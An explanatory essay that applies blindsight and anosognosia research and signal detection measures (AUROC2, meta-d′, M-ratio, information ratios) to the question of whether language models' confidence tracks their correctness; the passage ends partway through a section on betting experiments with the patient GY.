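# Measuring whether a language model knows what it knows, with methods from the neuropsychology of awareness

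## Knowing something and knowing that one knows it

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and judge one's own thinking, such as suspecting a mistake in a sum or feeling sure that one knows a name before recalling it. Being able to do something is separate from knowing whether one can do it, and brain damage can impair one without the other. The distinction is easy to overlook because most people judge their own thinking fairly well.

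DB lost the left half of his visual field in 1973, when surgeons removed a malformation from the back of his brain. Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, found that he could still tell in which of two intervals a faint striped patch had appeared there on 84% of trials, where chance would give 50%. He reported no awareness of the patches and said of trials in his blind field, "I'm just guessing". Another man, a patient with right-sided brain damage described in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect*, complained of no deficit and could not understand why nobody helped him get up to walk. When asked whether he could move his left hand, he seized it with his right hand and shook it vigorously.

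*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports that other patients with his condition say outright that they can raise a paralysed arm, and some claim movements that never happened. So patients can misjudge their abilities in either direction. DB does better than he says he can, while these patients do worse. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, can make both errors. It may answer correctly while expressing doubt, or invent an answer and state it as fact.

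Schacter (1990) proposed studying both kinds of patient together in *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness*. Neuropsychologists had by then learned a good deal about language, memory and reading but, in his view, rather little about awareness, so he suggested building on two phenomena. The first is implicit knowledge, which a person shows in what they do, without intention and with little or no awareness of having it. DB's condition, blindsight, is an example. The second is anosognosia, which is reduced awareness of one's own impairment.

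Schacter doubted that a single broken faculty of self-observation causes both kinds of unawareness, partly because of K.C., a man with profound amnesia after a head injury. K.C. learned to operate and program a small computer, though at each new session he did not know that he had ever used one. Yet he was substantially aware that his memory was bad. If a person can have one kind of unawareness without the other, there is good reason to test a language model for each separately, since a good result on one may be weak evidence about the other.

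Schacter also distinguished two explanations for such failures. One is that a general mechanism of awareness has broken down or lost its connection to a particular store of knowledge, so the information exists but does not reach awareness. The other is that the information awareness depends on is missing. Suppose someone reads the word "table" in a list and later, when asked to complete "tab" with the first word that comes to mind, says "table" because of the list. If the person has no record of when and where the word appeared, there is nothing to remember consciously, even if the general mechanism is intact. Schacter thought this second, more modest explanation could cover the evidence from amnesia, and that the best case for a lost connection came from patients who cannot recognise faces.

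Similarly, when a language model's statements of confidence are poor, either the model has no usable signal about whether it is right, or it has one that its statements do not reflect.

### The answer and the judgement about the answer

Each trial has two tasks. The type 1 task is the original question or judgement, such as "is this sentence positive or negative?" The type 2 task is a judgement about one's own answer, such as "how likely is it that I was right?" Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that a type 1 score compares responses with the state of the world, while a type 2 score compares confidence with whether the observer's own responses were correct.

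Blindsight research has tested knowing something separately from knowing that one knows it. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, describes a test in which a patient had four keys. He used two to indicate which way a spot had moved, guessing if necessary, and the other two to indicate whether he had had any experience of it at all. Strictly, the last two keys concerned his experience, not whether his answer was correct. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* reproduces a bedside interview that similarly tests the patient's arm and then the patient's knowledge of what the arm did: "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?"

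For a language model, the type 2 task is often just a second prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed each model a multiple-choice question and the answer it had given earlier. The model then had to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (a probability between 0 and 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

One such judgement proves very little. Fleming and Lau make this point about studies that ask people to rate their memory once, from 1 to 10, and then compare the rating with a test score. A large gap might come from a general reluctance to give low ratings or from real blindness to one's failures. Telling these apart takes many trials, each with its own answer and confidence rating.

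### Calibrated and still uninformative

With many trials, we can measure two different properties of confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the proportion of right answers. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says each time that it is 90% sure, and gets 90 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to trust, because it was just as sure of the ten wrong ones. Fleming and Lau describe a person with the reverse profile. She gets 60% of the questions right, and she is 90% confident in each right answer and 80% confident in each wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, which is far too high, but anyone who knew this pattern could tell all her right answers from her wrong ones.

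Two common scores show the contrast. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC2, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

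| | Always 90% sure; 90 of 100 right | 90% sure when right, 80% when wrong; 60 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 38 points |
| AUROC2 | 0.5 (no better than chance) | 1 (perfect) |

The 38 points come from sixty answers with a gap of 10 and forty with a gap of 80. This woman's fault is also the easier one to mend: read her 90 as 100 and her 80 as 0, and the error vanishes. No relabelling can help the model, because its single number contains nothing to bring out. (AUROC2 has a weakness of its own, in that it shifts with how well the observer does at the type 1 task. Psychologists developed a further measure, meta-d′, to deal with that.)

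Something close to the uninformative model occurs in practice. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics. They compared the models' verbal confidence, after calibration, with the agreement among ten answers sampled for the same question. On 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, verbal confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070). But it had only half the resolution, a measure of how far confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones (0.032 against 0.064). In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, verbal confidence never rose above 0.50. It stayed near the average success rate, like a forecaster who announces the yearly chance of rain every morning. Anyone choosing between the two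 signals on calibration error alone would have picked the one that was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Three places to read a model's confidence

A model can have more than one confidence signal because of how it produces an answer. It turns each token of the prompt, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list, drawing on the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

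The most obvious way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. It writes a reply such as "90%" or "almost certain" by the same token-by-token process that produced its answer. This is called verbal confidence, and for many commercial models it is the only measure of confidence available to outsiders.

A researcher with more access can use the model's probabilities instead of what it writes. If the options are (A), (B) and (C), the probability that the model gave to "(B)" is a measure of its confidence in that option, called token-probability confidence. This measure is harder to use with free answers, because "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer and divide the probability between them. One way to deal with this is to sample several answers and count how many agree in meaning, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

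A third measure uses the model's activations. The researcher records them for many questions, notes which questions the model answered correctly, and trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict correctness from the activations. The prediction comes from the probe alone, so the model does not need to be able to express it.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces part of how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produces its stated confidence from its activations. Information about confidence gathers at the line break just after the answer, most strongly around layers 21 to 25, before anything in the text indicates that a rating will be requested. It appears later, around layers 30 to 35, at the colon just before the model states its confidence. When the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from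 a low-confidence question, the model stated lower confidence in the same answer. Information at the line break also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so stated confidence reflects more than those probabilities.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that measures from token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests a possible reason. Token probabilities tracked whether the answer was correct, while stated confidence was closer to how likely the model was to stand by its answer rather than abstain. The gap can be wide in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9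 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong. Linear probes on the same questions reach an AUROC2 of 0.6 to 0.8.

This may be an example of what Schacter described, information that exists but does not get through. But a probe is a classifier that researchers train separately from the model, and it can succeed for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier given only the words of the question. In nine of eleven cases involving factual questions, the probe did no better than that classifier at the earliest layer where the probe worked at all. Some kinds of question are harder than others, and a probe that has only picked up on this does not show that the model knows anything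 about itself.

### What "awareness" covers

Schacter used "awareness" to mean experience itself, and borrowed the definition "the running span of subjective experience". None of the measurements above can show whether a person or system feels anything. They can support a narrower definition, in which awareness is what a person or system can report about its own knowledge, or use in deciding what to do.

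Fleming and Lau show why even very good type 2 data would not settle whether someone has conscious experience. A person who hallucinates vividly has conscious experience, but may score badly on metacognitive sensitivity because they are highly confident in wrong answers. Conversely, some blindsight patients develop a hunch that a stimulus is present, which can lift their type 2 score above chance even though they report no visual experience. If the score can fail to track experience in people, a model's score is weak evidence for or against experience.

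### The claim that models "mostly" know

In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early and influential study of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that the probability they gave to an option roughly matched how often such options were correct. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples, but it got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. The models were apparently better at comparing options than at judging whether any of them was right.

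The researchers then used type 2 tasks in the strict sense. They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". This probability was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50% without examples in the prompt, but became reasonably calibrated with twenty examples. They also added an output to the model and trained it to predict, before the model answered, whether the answer would be right. On trivia questions, these predictions reached an area under the curve of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. The version trained only on trivia reached just 0.606 on a story-completion task.

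The researchers worried that the extra output might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone, in which case its predictions would not be evidence of self-knowledge. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was modestly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is some evidence of knowledge specific to the model.

The title's claim that models "know" therefore rests mainly on token probabilities and on an extra output added to the model and trained. The researchers also tried training models to write their confidence as a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the extra output. They also briefly checked a model given further training from human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its calibration looked very poor, but a single rescaling of its probabilities largely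 corrected this, as relabelling did for the woman who was always too sure.

Later findings are more mixed. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey them in *Metacognition in LLMs* and judge the metacognitive sensitivity of language models to be generally weak to moderate. Models are often overconfident, but this varies with the task, and one study found them underconfident. On a few tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, commercial models have shown better metacognitive sensitivity than people, though some of those experiments used fewer than fifty examples.

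## How signal detection theory separates knowledge from self-knowledge

A low AUROC2 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. This can happen because the observer monitors itself badly, or because the questions are so hard that there is little evidence to monitor. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, offers a way to tell these two causes apart. It was first used for the simpler task of separating how well someone distinguishes two things from how readily they give one answer.

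### Two bell curves and a criterion

Suppose someone reads sentences and judges whether each is positive or negative. In signal detection theory, each sentence produces internal evidence, a single number that is higher the more positive the sentence seems. The values for negative sentences form a bell curve, and the values for positive sentences form a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value. The curves overlap, so some negative sentences seem more positive than some positive ones. The person sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

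Two proportions summarise the answers. The hit rate, H, is the share of positive sentences that the observer calls positive. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of negative sentences that the observer calls positive. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are then:

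d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is measured from the point where the curves cross, and a value above zero means that the observer requires more evidence before answering "positive".

An observer who says "positive" to 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. With equal numbers of each kind, 84% of the answers are right. A more cautious observer says "positive" to 50% of the positive sentences and 2.3% of the negative ones. Since z(0.023) ≈ −2, d′ is again 2, but c is 1 and only 74% of the answers are right. The two observers distinguish the sentences equally well, and the ten-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from the second observer's reluctance to say "positive".

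Researchers can check the signal detection model by changing the rewards for each answer, which makes the same observer more or less willing to say "positive". They plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each set of rewards, and the points form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the model is right, d′ determines the shape of the curve, and the criterion determines only the observer's position on it.

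### Confidence as a second decision

Signal detection theory can treat a confidence rating as a second decision, about whether the first was right. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that get high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that get high confidence. With ratings from 1 to 4, there are three places to draw the line between low and high confidence. Each gives one point on the type 2 curve, and AUROC2 is the area under that curve.

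Putting these two rates into the formula for d′ to get a "type 2 d′" is a problem because right and wrong answers do not form two bell curves. Among the sentences that an observer calls positive, the right answers come from the part of the positive curve above the criterion and the wrong ones from the tail of the negative curve above it, so both distributions are cut off on one side.

Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, calculated how much type 2 d′ depends on where an observer sets the criteria. For an observer with a d′ of 1 whose confidence used all the evidence behind the answers, type 2 d′ varied from 0.40 to 0.95 across criteria that an experiment might easily produce. With extreme criteria, it could fall below zero or exceed d′ itself.

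Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, set out a better model. It keeps the original two bell curves and adds two confidence cut-offs, one on each side of the criterion. Evidence beyond either cut-off gets high confidence, and evidence between them gets low confidence. If the upper cut-off is k, then for "positive" answers:

type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(k − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

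type 2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(k + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Each formula divides the area beyond the confidence cut-off by the area beyond the criterion. With d′ = 2, c = 0 and k = 1, the observer reports high confidence in 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones.

Once d′ and c are known, varying k traces out the entire type 2 curve. The theory therefore predicts how well an observer's confidence should separate its correct answers from its errors, given how well it does the original task.

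### Why AUROC2 rises with ability

Fleming and Lau illustrate the link with an observer who is only guessing. Half the answers are right by luck, so nothing in the evidence distinguishes them from the wrong ones, and self-monitoring could not identify them. As d′ grows, right answers increasingly come from strong evidence and wrong ones from weak evidence near the criterion, which makes them easier to tell apart.

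The table gives the AUROC2 of an ideal observer, one who uses all the evidence behind each answer when rating confidence. The values are for a criterion of 0 and a finely graded confidence scale.

| d′ | Answers that are right | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Self-monitoring is equally good in every row. If an observer's AUROC2 rises from 0.66 to 0.80 after a switch to easier questions, the rise alone is no reason to think its self-knowledge has improved. Barrett and colleagues showed that the type 1 criterion also affects the type 2 curve, even for an observer who uses all the available evidence.

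Fleming and Lau apply this to Kruger and Dunning's well-known finding that the people who do worst on a test also misjudge their performance the most. Kruger and Dunning concluded that incompetence makes people unable to recognize it. But people with a low d′ would give less informative ratings even if they monitored themselves perfectly. To show that they also monitor themselves worse, researchers need a measure that takes d′ into account.

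### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed such a measure, called meta-d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the real observer gave. Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, one can be divided by the other:

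M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency and interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating.

Two hypothetical observers each have d′ = 2 and c = 0, and each answers 84% of questions correctly. Both are highly confident in 72% of their correct answers. They differ only in how often they are highly confident in their wrong answers.

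The formulas give that figure for the ideal observer. High-confidence right answers must make up 0.72 × 0.84, or about 61%, of all answers, so the confidence cut-offs are 0.73 standard deviations either side of the criterion. With those cut-offs, 4.2% of all answers are both wrong and highly confident. Since 15.9% of answers are wrong, the ideal observer gives high confidence to about 26% of its errors.

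The second observer gives high confidence to 72% of its right answers and 51% of its errors. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce both rates, but none with a d′ of 2 would, so the second observer's meta-d′ is 1 and its M-ratio is 0.5.

| Per 1,000 answers | Ideal observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 606 | 606 |
| Right, low confidence | 235 | 235 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 42 | 81 |
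| Wrong, low confidence | 117 | 78 |
| AUROC2 (two confidence levels) | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Meta-d′ | 2 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who acted only on high-confidence answers would be wrong 6.5% of the time with the first observer and 11.8% with the second.

A third observer, with a d′ of 1 and perfect self-monitoring, would also have a meta-d′ of 1, and could have the same AUROC2 of 0.60 as the second. The confidence of these two observers is equally useful for deciding which answers to trust. Only the M-ratio shows that the third observer's confidence uses all of its weak evidence, while the second's uses only half of its stronger evidence.

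With more than two confidence levels, usually no value of meta-d′ makes the ideal observer's ratings match the real ones exactly. Software therefore finds the value that makes the observed ratings most probable, while keeping c/d′ fixed so that the ideal observer leans towards one answer about as much as the real one does.

It also fits a separate type 2 curve for each answer. Maniscalco and Lau show why with an example. The earlier observer, with d′ = 2 and confidence cut-offs at −1 and 1, gave high confidence to 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. If the cut-offs move to −1.5 and 0.76, the observer is stricter about one answer than the other. Pooled over both answers, it still gives high confidence to 14% of wrong answers, but to only 54% of right ones. Its confidence therefore looks less informative, although it still uses all its evidence.

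A low M-ratio can have different causes, which the ratio alone cannot distinguish. One is noise that enters the evidence before it reaches the confidence rating. Maniscalco and Lau simulated 10 million trials by an observer with a d′ of 2, adding noise with the same standard deviation as the evidence distributions, and meta-d′ fell to 1.07. Fleming and Lau note that confidence cut-offs that shift from trial to trial also lower the M-ratio, so an observer with a good sense of its own accuracy could still have a low ratio because it uses the rating scale inconsistently.

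### What the calculation assumes

The type 1 task has to be a choice between two options, because hits and false alarms are defined for two kinds of stimulus. Asking whether a sentence is positive or negative meets this requirement, but asking who wrote a poem does not. This restriction matters for much of the research on language models.

The usual calculation also assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. If one is wider, confidence may be more informative for one answer than the other even though self-monitoring is the same for both. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data from a model with curves of unequal width and from one with equal curves but different metacognitive ability for each answer. Each model fitted the other's data well, so ratings alone may not show which is correct. On his software's web page, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco recommends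 assuming equal widths unless researchers can estimate the widths without confidence ratings, for example by changing the rewards.

The evidence may also not follow bell curves. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) compares three ideal observers that each answer 70% of questions correctly. The first has evidence that follows the usual bell curves. The second always has equally strong evidence, so it is 70% sure of every answer. The third either knows the answer for certain or has no idea and guesses.

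All three use their evidence as well as possible, but the confidence of the one who either knows the answer or guesses is far more informative than the bell-curve model predicts for someone who is right 70% of the time. Meyen and colleagues note that general-knowledge questions can produce a pattern close to this, because people often either know a fact or don't. An M-ratio from such questions could therefore reflect the shape of the evidence more than self-monitoring.

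Difficulty should be roughly constant too. If a test mixes very easy and very hard questions, an observer can look good at self-monitoring just by being more confident on the easy ones. A single d′ for the whole test does not capture this variation in difficulty, so the M-ratio comes out too high.

Finally, the ideal observer bases its answer and its confidence on the same evidence. Real observers may not, and the M-ratio is meant to detect the difference. Barrett and colleagues tested this by changing the evidence available for confidence. When they weakened it, meta-d′ was below d′ in almost all cases, and when they strengthened it, meta-d′ was above d′.

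### When the M-ratio is above 1

When meta-d′/d′ is above 1, confidence is more informative than an ideal observer's would be at the same d′. One explanation is that more evidence arrives after the answer. People who answer quickly sometimes realise at once that they have made a mistake, and their confidence rating can reflect this even though their answer could not.

Dayan (2023) simulated a case like this in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. The part of the observer that answered had a d′ of 1. The part that rated confidence got a noisy copy of the same evidence, plus a second signal of its own. The M-ratio was 1.7 when the second signal was very noisy and 4.5 when it was much clearer.

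Clinical researchers sometimes adopt this explanation directly. *Metacognitive insight into cognitive performance in Huntington’s disease gene carriers* takes a ratio above 1 to imply that a person can draw on additional information about themselves or the task. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns against assuming this or assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost information. Mixing trials of different difficulty can raise the ratio, and unstable criteria can also move it away from 1.

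The M-ratio is also unreliable when d′ is small. If d′ is 0.2 and random error puts meta-d′ at 0.5, the M-ratio is 2.5, even though the observer has shown almost no ability to do the task or to judge its own answers. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, the level at which an unbiased observer is about 69% correct.

So an M-ratio above 1 is a reason to look for extra information. A researcher who thinks that information came from a second look at the question should test this directly, for instance by varying the time between the answer and the rating.

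### How well the measures work in practice

Barrett and colleagues found that, under the standard model, meta-d′ stays equal to d′ wherever the observer sets the criteria. But meta-d′ becomes unstable when the rates used to calculate it are close to 0 or 1, because tiny changes in the data then change z sharply. They suggest using meta-d′ only when all the relevant rates lie between 0.05 and 0.95. That rules out an observer who gives nearly every answer the highest confidence, as some small language models do.

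Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition using data from six large experiments in which people did two-choice perceptual tasks. To test whether each measure tracks metacognition, he altered the confidence ratings on a few trials, lowering them by one point for right answers and raising them by one point for wrong answers. All 17 measures fell. In one experiment, altering 2% of trials reduced average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% reduced it to 0.72.

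He then looked at how much each measure changes when it should stay the same. The table shows the size of the change in standard deviations (Cohen's d), averaged over three experiments. The first column compares easier with harder versions of a task. The second compares the same data after recoding the ratings towards higher or lower confidence.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence overall |
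|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |

Dividing by d′ removes most of the dependence on difficulty but overcorrects slightly, so people look a little less efficient on easier tasks. Subtracting d′ overcorrects much more. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) had already reached the same conclusion about the two methods from simulations and data.

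The results in the second column fit the theory less well. AUROC2 is supposed to be unaffected by how freely someone uses high ratings, but in these data it rose by half a standard deviation. The M-ratio rose less, but enough that a small difference between two groups might reflect only how freely each uses high ratings. Rahnev found that a bias towards one of the two answers had no significant effect on any measure, but only one experiment, with ten participants, was suitable for testing this.

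The M-ratio is also a poor way to rank individuals. Within a session, scores from odd and even trials correlated above 0.83 for every measure with 100 trials, but only 0.42 on average with 50. Agreement between days was much worse, with an M-ratio reliability of 0.42 (1 is perfect) even with 400 trials. Some of the disagreement between days may be real variation, and low reliability matters less when researchers compare the same people under two conditions.

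Rahnev nevertheless concludes that no other measure clearly beats the M-ratio, and recommends using it by default with at least one other measure. Meta-noise is a good second measure. It estimates the amount of noise that affects the confidence ratings but not the answers. Meta-noise falls slightly when people give higher confidence ratings, whereas the M-ratio rises, so a difference that appears on both is unlikely to come from a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

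### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan proposed a measure that needs no bell curves. It starts from the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, before anyone looks at the confidence rating. If a share p of answers are right, this uncertainty in bits is:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is 1 bit when half the answers are right, as for a coin toss, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. The measure is the average drop in this uncertainty once the confidence rating is known. Dividing that drop by the original uncertainty gives the metacognitive information ratio, which Dayan calls meta-I2r. The ratio runs from 0, when confidence gives no information about correctness, to 1, when the confidence rating is enough to tell whether an answer is correct.

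Suppose an observer gives 100 answers and 70 are right. It has high confidence in 60, of which 54 are right, and low confidence in 40, of which 16 are right.

| | Answers | Share right | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at confidence | 100 | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| High confidence | 60 | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Low confidence | 40 | 40% | 0.97 bits |

The average uncertainty after knowing the confidence is 0.6 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.67 bits. This is about 0.21 bits less than the original 0.88, so the ratio is 0.21 / 0.88 = 0.24.

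Only 40% of the low-confidence answers are right. In a two-choice task, this observer could do better by switching them all, which would turn 16 right answers into 24. An ideal observer would already have switched them, so the confidence ratings must draw on information that the answers did not use. On an open question, there may be no obvious alternative to switch to, and a 40% chance of being right can be the best available. The information measure works in both cases because it needs only the confidence ratings and a record of which answers were right.

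Unlike a low M-ratio, a low information ratio often doesn't reflect poor self-monitoring. The ideal observer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 1, has an information ratio of only 0.13. The second observer, with an M-ratio of 0.5, has an information ratio of 0.03. Even with perfect self-monitoring, most of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct remains, because the evidence that leads to a wrong answer often looks convincing.

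Real data show the same thing. One participant in Dayan's analysis judged the tilt of striped patches and was right on 855 of 998 trials. Only five of the 420 high-confidence answers were wrong. Yet confidence removed just 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer was right, a ratio of 0.16, because most of the right answers, like nearly all the wrong ones, were given with low confidence.

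Since the ratio still depends on how hard the task is, Dayan also offers a version that divides by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. This version behaves much like the M-ratio, but it again relies on the assumption that the evidence follows bell curves. To avoid that assumption, Meyen and colleagues suggest calculating the least and the most information that any observer with a given accuracy could provide, whatever the distribution of its evidence, and placing the real observer on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two. These limits apply to an observer that always gives its best guess, so that its answers in a two-choice task are never less than 50% likely to be right. For an observer like the one in the table, we would first need to reverse the low-confidence answers.

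Information measures are higher when ratings make finer distinctions. In the tilt experiment, participants' ratings carried more information on average as Dayan divided them into more levels, up to the ten he tried. A fair comparison between two observers therefore needs the same number of levels for both, and enough answers at each level to estimate how often those answers are right.

They also don't depend on what the ratings are called. An observer who said "certain" whenever it was probably wrong and "guessing" whenever it was probably right would get the same score as one who used the words normally. Anyone who believed that observer's ratings would trust the wrong answers, so calibration needs a separate check.

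## Patients who perform better than they report

The standard clinical test for a blind area in the visual field is a yes/no task. Patients look at a fixed point while small lights appear in different places, and press a button when they see one. If a patient never responds to lights on the right, the test can't show whether they have no sensitivity there or some sensitivity and a very strict criterion for reporting a light.

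In 1973 Pöppel, Held and Frost asked patients with damage at the back of the brain to look towards lights in the blind part of their visual field. According to *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*, the patients could do it, although they said they were unaware of the lights and had only guessed.

*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes similar tests that Weiskrantz and his colleagues tried on DB the following year. DB's eye movements matched the position of a light only weakly, but he was much more accurate when he reached for it with a finger, especially if the light was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. He probably recognized the X by the orientation of its lines rather than by seeing its shape. The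 philosopher Ian Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, points to later tests in which DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

Much of the later research concerns another man, GY, partly because metal clips in DB's brain prevent researchers from mapping DB's injury. When GY was eight, a traffic accident destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain. This is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. He lost the right half of his visual field and, as a boy, walked into lamp-posts. Yet when experimenters made him choose which way something in that half had moved, he was right almost every time in some conditions.

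### Could it just be caution?

In *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* (1983), Campion, Latto and Smith raised the main objection, which is that blindsight patients may have weak but ordinary conscious vision and be reluctant to say "yes" to such faint impressions.

The objection works because caution affects the two kinds of test differently. In a two-interval forced-choice task, a stimulus appears in either the first or second of two periods, and the patient must say which. The patient can choose whichever period gave the stronger impression without deciding whether either impression was strong enough to count as seeing.

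An observer with a d′ of 2 and a very strict criterion of 2 would say "yes" to only 16% of stimuli when asked "was anything there?", and would almost never say "yes" to a blank. If half the trials were blank, 58% of the answers would be right. In the forced-choice task, the same observer would be right 92% of the time. Someone comparing these percentages might conclude that the observer was responding to stimuli without seeing them, but the only difference is the criterion.

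GY is cautious about saying yes. Phillips reports that in 1998 Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's criterion at about 2 in the yes/no task and about 0 in forced choice.

What caution cannot do is change sensitivity, so Azzopardi and Cowey compared sensitivity directly. Forced choice gives the observer two periods to compare, and theory predicts that this raises d′ by a fixed factor:

d′ (forced choice) = √2 × d′ (yes/no)

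If GY were merely cautious, his two scores should fit this formula. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, stress that the 1997 experiment estimated yes/no sensitivity from a full ROC curve, so the estimate did not depend on the two bell curves being equally wide. The formula held for GY's normal field. It failed for stationary patterns in his blind field, where his forced-choice sensitivity was higher than the formula predicts from his yes/no sensitivity. It held again for moving stimuli in the blind field, tested in 1998. So caution alone may explain his denials about movement, but it does not explain those about stationary patterns.

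In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) found the same gap in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The gap did not appear when the monkeys saw very faint stimuli in their normal field, a comparison that tests whether blindsight is just faint vision.

The full ROC curve matters here because ordinary d′ can overestimate sensitivity. In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalysed 11 visual detection datasets and found that ordinary d′ was about 30% higher than a measure that allows for unequal variance. The overestimate was larger for people with stricter criteria, so with someone as strict as GY, ordinary d′ would tend to hide a gap of this kind.

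Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested in 2001 how the cautious-observer account could still be right. The yes/no calculation assumes a steady criterion. If the criterion moves from trial to trial, it affects the scores in the same way as extra noise in the evidence. An observer with a true d′ of 2, whose criterion varied with the same standard deviation as the evidence, would seem to have a d′ of 1.4. Forced-choice scores would not be affected, since they don't depend on a criterion. The order of GY's responses gave some support to this idea.

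### Betting on the answers

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) had GY bet on his answers so that they would not have to ask him about his awareness. In the experiment, as described in Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, GY said whether a faint, small grating was present in his blind field, then bet a small or large sum on being right. He was right on 70% of trials but bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. He did bet high when he was aware of the stimulus.

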